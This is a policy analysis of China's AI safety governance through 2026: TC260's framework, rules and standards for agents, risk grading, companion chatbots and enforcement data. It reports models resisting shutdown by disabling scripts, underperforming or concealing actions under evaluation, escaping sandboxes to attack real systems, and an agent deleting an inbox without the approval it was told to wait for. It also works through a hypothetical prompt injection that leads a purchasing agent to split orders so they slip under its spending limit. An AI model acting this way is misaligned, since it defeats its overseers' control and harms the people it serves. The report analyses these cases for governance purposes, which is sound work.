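A box in the TC260 text on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes three kinds of incident from industry reports. Some models kept working despite an order to shut down, having changed or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment to improve their scores and entered real systems.

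The box names no company, but its last case closely resembles the intrusion of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Chinese models have shown similar behaviour. In August, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from real systems.

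TC260 concluded that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, to interrupt it and to trust the results of safety tests. Reliable test results matter a great deal for China because its supervision of chatbots depends on tests before release. If a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, a high score on a thousand risky questions is weaker evidence of how it will behave with the public.

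The preface also raises Zheng's concern. It says AI is starting to improve itself, and calls for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 proposes that countries study common rules for catastrophic risks. In the same opening pages, however, it calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

Version 3.0 is still guidance, but regulators can measure companies against it, as Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级!* (2026).

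Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write the framework, described the intended system of checks in CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards.

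A separate CAC-linked report on advanced AI appeared the same month. Samm Sacks (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology policy, wrote in the newspaper *Al Bayan* that at first glance it could pass for an American or European memo on AI safety. The report covers attacks on power, transport and health systems as well as catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommends evaluation before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

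### What supports the framework

Five other documents and bodies deal with parts of the same problem. Only the ethics-review measures impose duties.

| | Does it bind anyone? | What triggers action? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethics-review measures (2023)** | Yes: institutions that do ethically sensitive research | The start of a project | The institution's own committee, and outside experts for listed projects |
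| **Emergency-response guidelines (2025)** | No | An incident, graded by severity | The company assesses its own response |
| **AI Safety Commitments (2024)** | No: a voluntary pledge | The release of a model, then continued use | The company tests its own models |
| **China AI Safety and Development Association (2025)** | No | Nothing fixed | It has no power to inspect |
| **Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025)** | No | A model nears or crosses a danger line | The developer that adopts it |

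**Ethics review.** Trial measures in force since December 2023 require universities, institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee, which approves a project before it begins. Outside experts must also review some projects, including those on highly autonomous decision systems for situations that threaten safety or health, and those on algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions.

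This gives ethics review an advantage over the chatbot tests, because a committee can object before anyone has built the system. But most of the committee's members may work for the institution that wants the project to go ahead. The list is also based on what systems are intended to do, so a general model with unintended dangerous abilities could be left out of the outside review. TC260 added voluntary guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications in May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, a law firm that tracks Chinese AI rules.

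TC260 issued emergency response guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025, after a draft in December 2024. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follow the stages of China's emergency law: preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery.

A company should already have a plan in case someone plants a backdoor in its chatbot. Automatic monitoring of prompts and answers should reveal the odd behaviour. The company then grades the incident, contains it and later assesses how well it responded. These steps would be much less useful against a model that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. In *AI Safety in China #23*, Concordia AI found that the guidelines refer only briefly to the most severe risks.

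In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and attack their own systems to find weaknesses (red teaming). An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

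None of the promises that Zhang and colleagues quote specifies a test result that would oblige a company to withhold a model. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which companies keep their promises. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They presented it as China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. The association convened the session at which companies updated their commitments. It gives foreign institutes a point of contact but cannot order companies to hand over models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*,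 call its emergence a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial challenges at home and growing tension abroad.

**Yellow and red lines.** Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the most specific of these documents in July 2025. Their framework sets two lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control:

1. Before training, a developer estimates what the model will be able to do, using the known relation between a model's size and its performance.
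2. Before release, the developer tests for dangerous abilities. For biology it can use existing sets of questions, such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.
3. If the model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before it continues.
4. If the model crosses a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, the developer may have to restrict its release or further development.
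5. After release, the developer keeps monitoring.

This comes closest to a rule for when to stop. But each developer decides whether to adopt it and then judges its own model. A company in a close race has a strong incentive to find that its model is just below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory. They argue that the idea fits the first two stages of China's emergency law, because setting a danger threshold counts as preparation and repeated testing counts as monitoring. California already requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China could write a similar duty into its rules without a new theory of regulation. It would need people who can judge the tests, and Wang Zhiwei's remarks suggest that such people are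 scarce.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of leading American AI laboratories said that development was moving too fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated way to slow it. He wanted independent evaluators inside the laboratories, with ongoing access while a model is being trained, and checkpoints that apply once a model shows specified dangerous abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress in AI "should be slower".

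Beijing responded with hostility. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports a sharp rebuke from Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, on 14 September. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), the ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". The day before Guo's rebuke, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

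Yet TC260 published its account of models that resist shutdown on the same day as Guo's rebuke. Two weeks earlier, on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance over advanced models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, as Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports. On 15 September Guo took a milder line. In remarks carried by ETV Bharat, he said no country or company could solve the problem alone and cited version 3.0 as part of China's efforts.

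The rebuke makes more sense as a response to the politics of Amodei's essay than to its account of the risks. Amodei had described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, and a Chinese official could hardly endorse a plan on those terms, whatever he thought of the danger. A slowdown might also keep competitors in their current order, which is unattractive to a country trying to catch up. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ on how they frame and rank them.

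Some Chinese experts also object that the United States leads the conversation on AI safety while it lacks a basic federal framework of its own, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports. They have a point about legislation, but Amodei's plan would apply while a model is being developed, a stage that China's rules barely cover. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms once a company offers a service to the public, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role in a Chinese laboratory while it develops a model.

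Neither government wanted a slowdown. Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. During the visit, Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control, and the two sides arranged further talks.

### Real concern or a bid for influence

Sceptics doubt that Beijing's language about severe risk is sincere, because China has often raised American export controls alongside safety. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect it to use safety talks as cover for objecting to those controls. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst named Hart said that Beijing had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge.

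The framework partly supports the sceptics' view. TC260 has tied it to Xi's diplomatic initiative since the first version and publishes it in both Chinese and English. OhmyNews points out that an appendix to version 3.0 includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides among its principles for trustworthy AI. These are familiar demands of Chinese foreign policy and would not stop a model from disabling its shutdown script. Lim concludes that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set AI standards.

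But a wish for influence cannot explain everything. Xi spoke about early warning and emergency response to the Politburo, a domestic audience, and China's emergency planners put AI in a domestic plan that few foreigners read. Officials have also become more specific as the incidents have accumulated, and Wang Zhiwei admitted to weaknesses in testing that a propagandist would have left out. Sacks warns against assuming that China holds a single view. Chen's article was about hostile forces using AI for "cognitive warfare" against the Party, while the CAC-linked report was about machines that people cannot stop.

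Both motives are probably at work. A government that fears an accident has good reason to want a say in the rules that might prevent one. It is harder to tell how much China would give up to reduce the risk. Officials have warned about loss of control in every version of the framework, but they have not required developers to test for it, to publish a danger threshold or to stop when a model crosses one. Such rules would slow Chinese companies down and be much stronger evidence of concern than another warning.

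## From 2025: rules for AI agents, graded supervision and the question of an AI law

In China's chatbot tests, assessors put questions to a model and judge its answers. These tests would miss harm that an AI agent causes by editing files, running programs or spending money. In 2026 regulators began to write rules for agents' actions, though most are still advisory or in draft. Over the same period the government issued separate rules for chatbots that act as companions and postponed a general AI law.

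### Why chatbot rules fit agents poorly

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do something unsafe while they work, regardless of what they write in reply. The researchers gave nine models a simulated office workspace and tools to list, read and write files. Each conversation began with harmless edits and later included a risky request. The researchers counted a failure only if a file ended up in an unsafe state they had specified in advance.

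The models failed 44.4% of the time overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite failed more than 80% of the time. The researchers wrote these conversations to provoke failures, so the rates in ordinary office work should be much lower.

The software around a model, called a harness, also affects the result because it determines what tools the model has and which of its requests the computer carries out. In one harness GPT-5.3 failed only 3.8% of the time, but it also did less of the legitimate work. An agent app built on another developer's filed model relies on tests of the model without the new tools, so those tests are weak evidence of how the agent will behave.

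Nor do the generative AI measures require a filing when a company lets an agent loose only on its own accounts.

Security problems with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works directly on a person's computer, gave regulators a practical reason to act in the spring of 2026. Many Chinese users had installed it. A national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with it between 14 and 28 April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. A separate state centre found counterfeit OpenClaw add-ons that contained Trojan viruses.

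### The May 2026 policy on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state economic planner) and MIIT issued *Implementation Opinions* on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation. Much of the Opinions promotes the industry. It lists 19 areas where the agencies want agents to spread, from farming advice to court paperwork, and supports a State Council target of more than 70% adoption for agents and new smart devices by 2027. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* points out that the policy came just over two weeks after the government blocked a foreign takeover of the Chinese-founded agent company Manus.

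The policy is not legislation and sets no fines or deadlines. Many of its 38 items are requests for officials and companies to "explore", "study" or "improve" something. Its main legal effect will come through the standards and ministry rules that follow it.

The agencies list **operational loss of control** as a technical risk, alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities, but do not define it. In remarks translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official traced such risks to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. The term therefore seems to mean an agent that exceeds its authority or that its operator can no longer direct. This is a more ordinary problem than the self-copying AI in the Governance Framework.

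Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears about agents overstated. They say the frightening scenarios depend on agents having unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can shut it down. This is a good argument for building such limits, but it depends on the limits holding. OpenAI's limits on its agents' access failed two months later in the attack on Hugging Face.

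The policy's most quoted demand is for detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. In the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English version, the phrase comes in an item on software tools. The agencies call for better detection of abnormal behaviour so that these four abilities improve, but they do not name anyone who must have the tools. This is weaker than the requirement on developers that The Standard describes.

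**The user's final decision** is more firmly grounded in the policy text. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. Users must know about the agent's autonomous decisions and make the final decision on them, and the agent must stay within its authorisation. The policy does not specify which decisions belong in each group.

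Supervision would depend on where people use the agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, reports to the authorities, and rules set by platforms and industry bodies.

### A purchasing agent goes wrong

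Suppose a company uses an agent to buy food for its canteens. Only the manager may choose new suppliers. The agent must ask her about any order above 5,000 yuan, but may place smaller orders with approved suppliers on its own.

One night the agent reads a supplier's price list where somebody has hidden an instruction to buy cooking oil at once, in lots below 5,000 yuan. It prepares four orders of 4,800 yuan each. Each order is within the agent's authority, but their total of 19,200 yuan defeats the purpose of the limit. The agent's messages are polite and lawful throughout, so a test of its text would not detect the problem.

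- **Detect.** A monitor that checks each order against the limit sees no problem. A better one notices that the canteens normally buy oil once a fortnight, and raises an alarm after the second order.
- **Intervene.** The system pauses the agent and shows the manager the orders and the page that prompted them.
- **Block.** It cancels the two orders still waiting and suspends the agent's access to the payment account. This control should be in the payment system, because an agent may disregard a written instruction to stop.
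- **Recover.** The manager tries to reverse the two orders already placed, worth 9,600 yuan. Engineers remove the hidden instruction from the agent's memory so that it does not try again the next night. If the supplier is a fraud, the money may be gone.

The manager's right to the final decision is useful only if the agent pauses before it pays. If she learns about the orders at breakfast, she has little left to decide. Asking her to approve every tray of eggs would not help either, since she would soon approve everything without reading it. Instructions alone are also unreliable. Bisconti and colleagues cite a researcher at Meta who reported that an OpenClaw agent began deleting her inbox although she had told it to wait for approval.

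The policy would probably treat this agent as low-risk office software, so the company would have to assess it itself. The policy also does not settle whether the canteen company, the agent's developer or the supplier bears the loss, which would be a matter for ordinary contract and liability law.

### TC260's working group on AI safety

The detailed requirements will come mostly from TC260. On 20 March 2026 the committee announced a new working group on AI safety standards, WG9, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes WG9's first meeting, held in Zhuhai around the start of April. The group had 89 member organisations at the time, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai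 AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the voluntary framework of yellow and red lines.

The members discussed eight proposals for new standards and five standards in progress. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended a second meeting, held in Shanghai in May, and discussed 16 proposed national standards.

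Like WG9, TC260's data security group is working on standards for agents. It has proposed one for the data that agents handle. Software would check an agent's authority each time it retrieved data, used a tool or wrote to its long-term memory. For some high-impact uses, two people would have to approve an action. A summary that an agent made from private data would receive the same protection as the original. Otherwise, an agent might get around the protection by condensing a customer's medical history into one line and passing it on.

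A separate series, GB/Z 185-2026, deals with how agents identify and communicate with one another. etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布* (2026) reports that the seven standards cover subjects including identity codes, descriptions of agents' capabilities, and tool use. SAMR plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time. The series is part of a programme of 146 national AI standards, according to Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026).

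| Document | Main subject | Stage reached | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Permissions, tools, human intervention, shutdown | Project approved, July 2026 | Yes, once in force |
| Basic security requirements for human-like services | Content, data and risk management | In drafting; approval expected April 2027 | Yes, once in force |
| Practice guide on agent interaction | Identity, access control and secure communication | Comments closed 12 August 2026 | No |
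| Agent interconnection series, GB/Z 185-2026 | Identity, discovery and tool use | Published June 2026 | No; identity codes may become mandatory |
| Methods for grading AI applications | Risk factors and five grades | Draft published July 2026 | Probably not |

TC260 published the draft practice guide in late July (MLex, *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation* gives the consultation's closing date.

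### The mandatory standard for agents

The standard with the most legal weight is *Basic Security Requirements for Intelligent Agent Applications*. The CAC proposed it, and the Standardization Administration approved it in July 2026 as a project for a mandatory national standard. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the world. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with a standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

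SESEC's account of the proposal includes:

- a way to identify each agent;
- controls on its access to the device and to tools;
- limits on the data it collects and uses;
- human intervention in high-risk operations;
- protection against malicious inputs and harmful outputs;
- logs and continuous monitoring;
- a way to block abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down in an emergency.

Device makers, developers and operators would all have duties. This matters for the canteen's agent because one firm could build the model, another connect it to a bank account and a third run it.

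The proposal turns the goals of the May policy into rules regulators could enforce. Because the standard is mandatory, the emergency stop would become a condition of sale. Xinhua reports that the drafters want requirements laboratories can test, which will support supervision, market access and technical assessments.

The project was approved without a published text, pass marks or completion date, so it is too early to say how hard the tests will be. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at China Mobile, proposes 55 measures in four groups, with inspection of the agent at rest, tests while it runs, and simulated attacks. The proposal was submitted to an international internet standards body and is separate from the Chinese standard, but it suggests that the lead drafter does not want to rely on a bank of questions.

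Some participants in the April meeting opposed a mandatory standard, saying that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and early binding rules might hold back innovation. The complaint about definitions is fair, because Chinese apps use the same word, 智能体, for software that carries out tasks and for custom chatbots with invented personalities, and the two need different safeguards. The argument from immaturity is less convincing for basic controls, because requiring a log or a working off switch does not depend on a settled theory of agents.

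Xinhua describes the standard as covering agent products and services for the public. If the final text keeps that scope, the standard will not apply to an experimental agent inside a developer's own laboratory.

### Grading applications by risk

On 15 July 2026, TC260 published a draft standard on how to classify and grade the security of AI applications. China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and calls the consultation unusually long. The year is probably a mistake, since 13 September 2026 is 60 days after publication.

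A developer or operator first classifies the application by three factors:

- **Scenario:** the sector and setting, such as finance, health care or education.
- **Task:** whether the system generates content, supports a decision or controls something itself.
- **Capability:** how able and autonomous the system is.

It then considers how likely each risk is and how bad the result would be. The five grades are low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. The risks fall into five domains, and the whole application gets the highest grade that applies.

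The table grades two invented applications, one that writes the minutes of company meetings and one that runs a city's electricity network, switching lines on and off without an engineer's approval. The grades are estimates because they depend on how one weighs likelihood against severity.

| | Minutes writer | Electricity controller |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Ordinary office | Essential public service |
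| Task | Generates content | Controls equipment |
| Capability | Summarises one recording at a time | Plans and acts across the whole network |
| Cyber systems | General: confidential talk could leak | Major: an intruder could use its access |
| Information | General: it may misreport a decision | Low |
| Physical world | Low | Extraordinarily major: hospitals could lose power |
| Cognition and wider effects | Low | Relatively serious: engineers may lose the skill to take over |
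| Ethics | Low | General: it chooses which districts lose power first |
| **Overall grade** | **General** | **Extraordinarily major** |

Under the rule of the highest grade, a company cannot offset a severe risk in one domain with low risks in others. If the electricity controller scored well in four domains, the danger of a blackout would still decide its grade. But the rule is crude, because an application with one major risk gets the same grade as one with five.

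Judging by China Briefing's account, the grades do not yet carry different duties. It expects that regulators might later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing requirements to the higher grades. These could well include the filing, testing and recall measures that the May policy sets out for sensitive sectors. State-owned companies may start asking for a grade sooner, when they buy software.

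China Briefing also tells companies to expect repeated reassessment and to decide in advance what should trigger it, but lists no triggers from the draft. A change in any of the three factors could be a trigger. If the minutes writer gained the power to pay invoices mentioned in a meeting, its task would change from generating content to taking action. Moving it from an office to a hospital ward would change the scenario, and giving it a much stronger model would change its capability.

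If companies grade their own agents and higher grades bring higher costs, they will be tempted to claim that an agent only gives advice when it can also act. Regulators would need to check the software's permissions rather than rely on its marketing.

### Human-like services

The rules on companion chatbots are further along than those on agents. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final *Interim Measures* with four other departments in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that simulate a human personality or offer sustained emotional interaction.

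According to Legal 500, providers must make clear to users that they are talking to AI, guard against emotional dependence, protect minors and other vulnerable people, and not manipulate users. The measures also require security assessments and algorithm filings, and they propose a state-supported platform where companies can test services in a sandbox.

These rules address a danger that a single answer may not reveal. An AI companion that says "I missed you today" breaks no content rule and might comfort a widower who uses it for ten minutes in the evening, but if it says this every time a lonely teenager tries to log off, it could help make the teenager dependent on it. An assessor would have to look at weeks of use to tell the two cases apart.

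When the measures took effect, TC260 was still working on the mandatory standard for how to do this, and its leaders expected approval nine months later, in April 2027, according to SESEC. The draft has a basic and an enhanced level. Participants disagreed about overreliance, child protection, whether two levels are enough, and how users can make an AI companion delete its memories of them. Until the standard is ready, companies have general duties but little guidance on what counts as excessive dependence.

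In early July, Yicai reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had withdrawn the custom-agent features from Doubao and Qwen, and that users complained of a blanket removal. The timing suggests that the companies acted out of caution over the new measures. If so, the rules changed products before anyone had to enforce them, but users who had done nothing harmful also lost the features.

The CAC has also drafted separate measures for digital virtual humans, such as computer-generated presenters. A virtual shop assistant that befriends customers and orders goods for them might eventually fall under all three sets of rules, for virtual humans, companions and agents.

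### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI innovation and strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. It is addressed to the government, so a company cannot breach it.

Ministries can cite the article when they write new AI measures, but it does little to solve the problem of penalties. The amendment raised fines for several offences, including some involving data and prohibited content. The authorities could use those provisions if the canteen's agent leaked customers' records, but probably not if it only bought too much oil.

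### The general AI law that has not arrived

In June 2023 the State Council's annual legislative plan listed a draft artificial intelligence law for submission to the legislature, and the 2024 plan listed it again. Scholars had already begun to write texts of their own. Legal 500 describes the two best-known:

- The **Model Artificial Intelligence Law**, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator, set special duties for foundation models (the large general models on which others build), and require licences for high-risk activities.
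- The **scholars' draft** from China University of Political Science and Law would regulate by risk, control advanced systems more closely and set out fuller rules on liability.

Neither has legal force. They show what Chinese legal experts think a general law could add, but not what the government intends to adopt.

The official plan then became less specific. China Briefing says that China removed a comprehensive AI law from its 2025 agenda and chose pilots, standards and targeted rules. Legal 500 says that the legislature included AI legislation in its plans for both 2025 and 2026. Both can be true if the plans kept AI as a subject but no longer promised one comprehensive statute. The State Council's 2026 plan supports this reading, since its wording could lead to one law or several. According to China Policy, the plan calls for faster work on legislation for the "healthy development"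 of AI, together with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses.

Legal 500 found no official draft of a general AI law by mid-2026. A major Chinese law usually goes through three readings over many months, so such a law was very unlikely to be in force by December.

Supporters of separate rules value speed. Legal 500 calls this the "small-incision" approach, in which officials make a limited rule for a new product and rely on existing laws for the rest. The measures on AI companions took effect about seven months after the draft, and few legislatures could bring a statute into force that quickly. A general law written in 2023 would probably have barely covered agents. It might also have made companies wait. According to The Standard, Chinese firms delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules.

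China has been slower to regulate agents. The three agencies responded quickly to OpenClaw, but their policy binds no company, and the mandatory standard was still at an early stage in July. Separate rules also accumulate, so one product may need an algorithm filing, a generative AI filing, a risk grade and a check against several standards, each with its own definitions.

The better case for a general law is that it could do things ministries cannot. It could create licences, which Chinese law does not let a ministry do through its own measures, and set large fines for dangerous AI as such. It could also settle who pays when an agent causes a loss, and cover powerful systems that a company uses only internally. Ethics review, which has had AI-specific measures since March 2026, currently comes closest to covering those systems.

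A general law could be useful without replacing the CAC's rules. A short statute on penalties, licences, liability and internal use would fill the main gaps, and ministries could keep writing detailed rules for each new product. Legislators may find drafting the law less of an obstacle than deciding how much control they want over the most advanced developers while the government is urging them to catch up with American rivals.

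## What enforcement and independent tests show about the civilian regime

The CAC publishes how many AI services it has accepted and how much content its campaigns have dealt with, but not how any service performed in its tests. Police inspections and researchers' own tests of Chinese models provide better evidence on safety.

### Services filed and registered

Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the national regulator by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that use models filed by others. The 133 filings added in September and October included three services that run on phones and one that simulates human interaction.

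The earlier totals in the table also come from the CAC. They appear in Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025); Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*; MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026); and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

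| End of | Services filed | Apps and functions registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Registrations have sped up. Local offices added 68 in May and June 2026, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. The CAC began a campaign against unregistered AI products in April, which may explain part of the rise, though more companies were probably also adding chatbots to their apps.

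These figures do not count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* analysed more than 6,000 registry records and found that a model family usually appears once, however many versions follow. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. The registry does not include internal use, unpublished research or overseas operations.

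The CAC's latest notice supports Qian's point about versions. It records changed details for only one filed service in two months, while Qian lists ten models or versions that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released in 2025. A test that a company passed in 2024 may therefore be poor evidence about the model its customers use today.

The notices also cover only approvals. They omit how many companies applied, how many the CAC refused and how many gave up, so nobody outside the government can calculate a refusal rate. Qian estimates that approval usually takes two to five months for a company's own model and two to three months for an app built on an existing one, though this varies widely between cases.

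### What a filing costs and who does the work

There appears to be no official figure for the cost of a filing, but the national standard gives a rough idea of the labour. If people also judge the refusal tests, they must check at least 5,600 documents and answers for a text-only chatbot. At two minutes each, that is about 187 hours, or nearly five weeks' work for one person. The company must also write the test questions, check licences and personal information, and repeat any test it fails.

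A large developer would hardly notice this expense. A delay of several months could do it more harm, because competitors may release better models in the meantime. For foreign companies, the main burden may be redesigning the product. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) warns that filing can affect a product's model, hosting, data flows and choice of Chinese operating company. The guide is for prospective clients of a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, and the firm has a commercial reason to stress the difficulties.

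Companies do most of the assessment themselves. Guangzhou's official filing guide lists four documents for an ordinary algorithm filing: a signed undertaking, an account of who is responsible for the algorithm's safety, a self-assessment, and the text for publication. If a company hires an outside assessor instead, it chooses and pays the assessor.

### What the campaigns count

The CAC runs regular campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). Its 2026 campaign on AI began in April with a phase aimed at companies. Officials looked for unfiled models, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July they had dealt with over 14,000 websites, apps and agents, more than 6 million items of content and 26,000 accounts, according to the CAC notice carried by Xinhua. They had also taken down nine open-source datasets.

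Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that the authorities "removed" the 14,000 products. The Chinese notice uses a broader word, 处置, which means "dealt with" and can cover a correction order as well as a closure. The figure also includes agents, which may be just custom characters that users made in a few minutes. Comparing the 14,000 products with the 1,245 filed services therefore does not show that most Chinese AI is unlawful.

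The second phase dealt mainly with what people publish. By the start of September, officials and platforms had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, Xinhua reported. Six of the seven groups of typical cases concerned users' accounts. Some users had used AI to turn classic novels into lurid nonsense, and others had faked disaster scenes or celebrities' faces. The seventh group concerned platforms whose chat agents produced pornography and other material harmful to children. In November, the CAC reported action against a further 47,000 items and 3,961 accounts in a drive against AI impersonation of public figures, according to ITHome.

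None of the cases concerned help with weapons or cyberattacks. The July notice does credit the developer MiniMax with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, but gives no test results.

The penalties in 2025 similarly concerned mostly content and failure to file or register, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review. In Shanghai, 15 large platforms and the city's AI companies had removed 820,000 items and 2,700 agents by June. That month the city's CAC office summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, an app whose AI characters had produced vulgar conversations.

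The totals show that the authorities are active, but not whether AI services have become safer. A larger number could mean more violations, a wider search or better detection software. The notices for both phases also omit the number of companies punished and the total value of any fines.

### Two cases from violation to sanction

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that ByteDance's video editor Jianying, its character-chat app Maoxiang and its image and video generation website Jimeng AI had not properly labelled AI-generated content. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling measures. etnet reported that local officials, directed by the CAC, summoned the company, ordered it to correct the fault, issued a warning and required strict treatment of the staff responsible. The announcement did not mention a fine or a suspension of the products.

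Officials ordered an unnamed small company in Sichuan to take its program inside WeChat offline, according to a CAC list of ten cases that Xinhua published in September 2026. The program offered AI chat and image generation without visible labels, hidden labels in the files' metadata, or labels on content that users exported. The company had also skipped the required security assessment.

The missing assessment does not fully explain the harsher result. A Jiangsu company on the same list had run two websites that passed users' questions to several large models, also without an assessment. It received only a warning, a correction order and a demand to discipline those responsible. The CAC did not explain the difference, which may reflect the number of faults, a company's willingness to fix them, or the judgement of local officials.

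Neither of the two AI cases on the list led to a fine, but six of the other eight did. Those eight concerned matters such as hacked websites and leaked data. This is consistent with the generative AI measures, which contain no fines of their own. But an order to take a product offline can hurt a small company far more than a modest fine.

### What the police found at filed services

During 2026, the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau had local police inspect AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration. The bureau published its findings on 6 December, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

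More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with the source, annotation or use of training data. One leading developer left its annotators' qualifications and training entirely to a contractor and knew nothing about either. Over 200 services had not complied with China's compulsory scheme for grading and protecting networks. Attackers could get past some models' safeguards and extract personal information or access keys for other systems.

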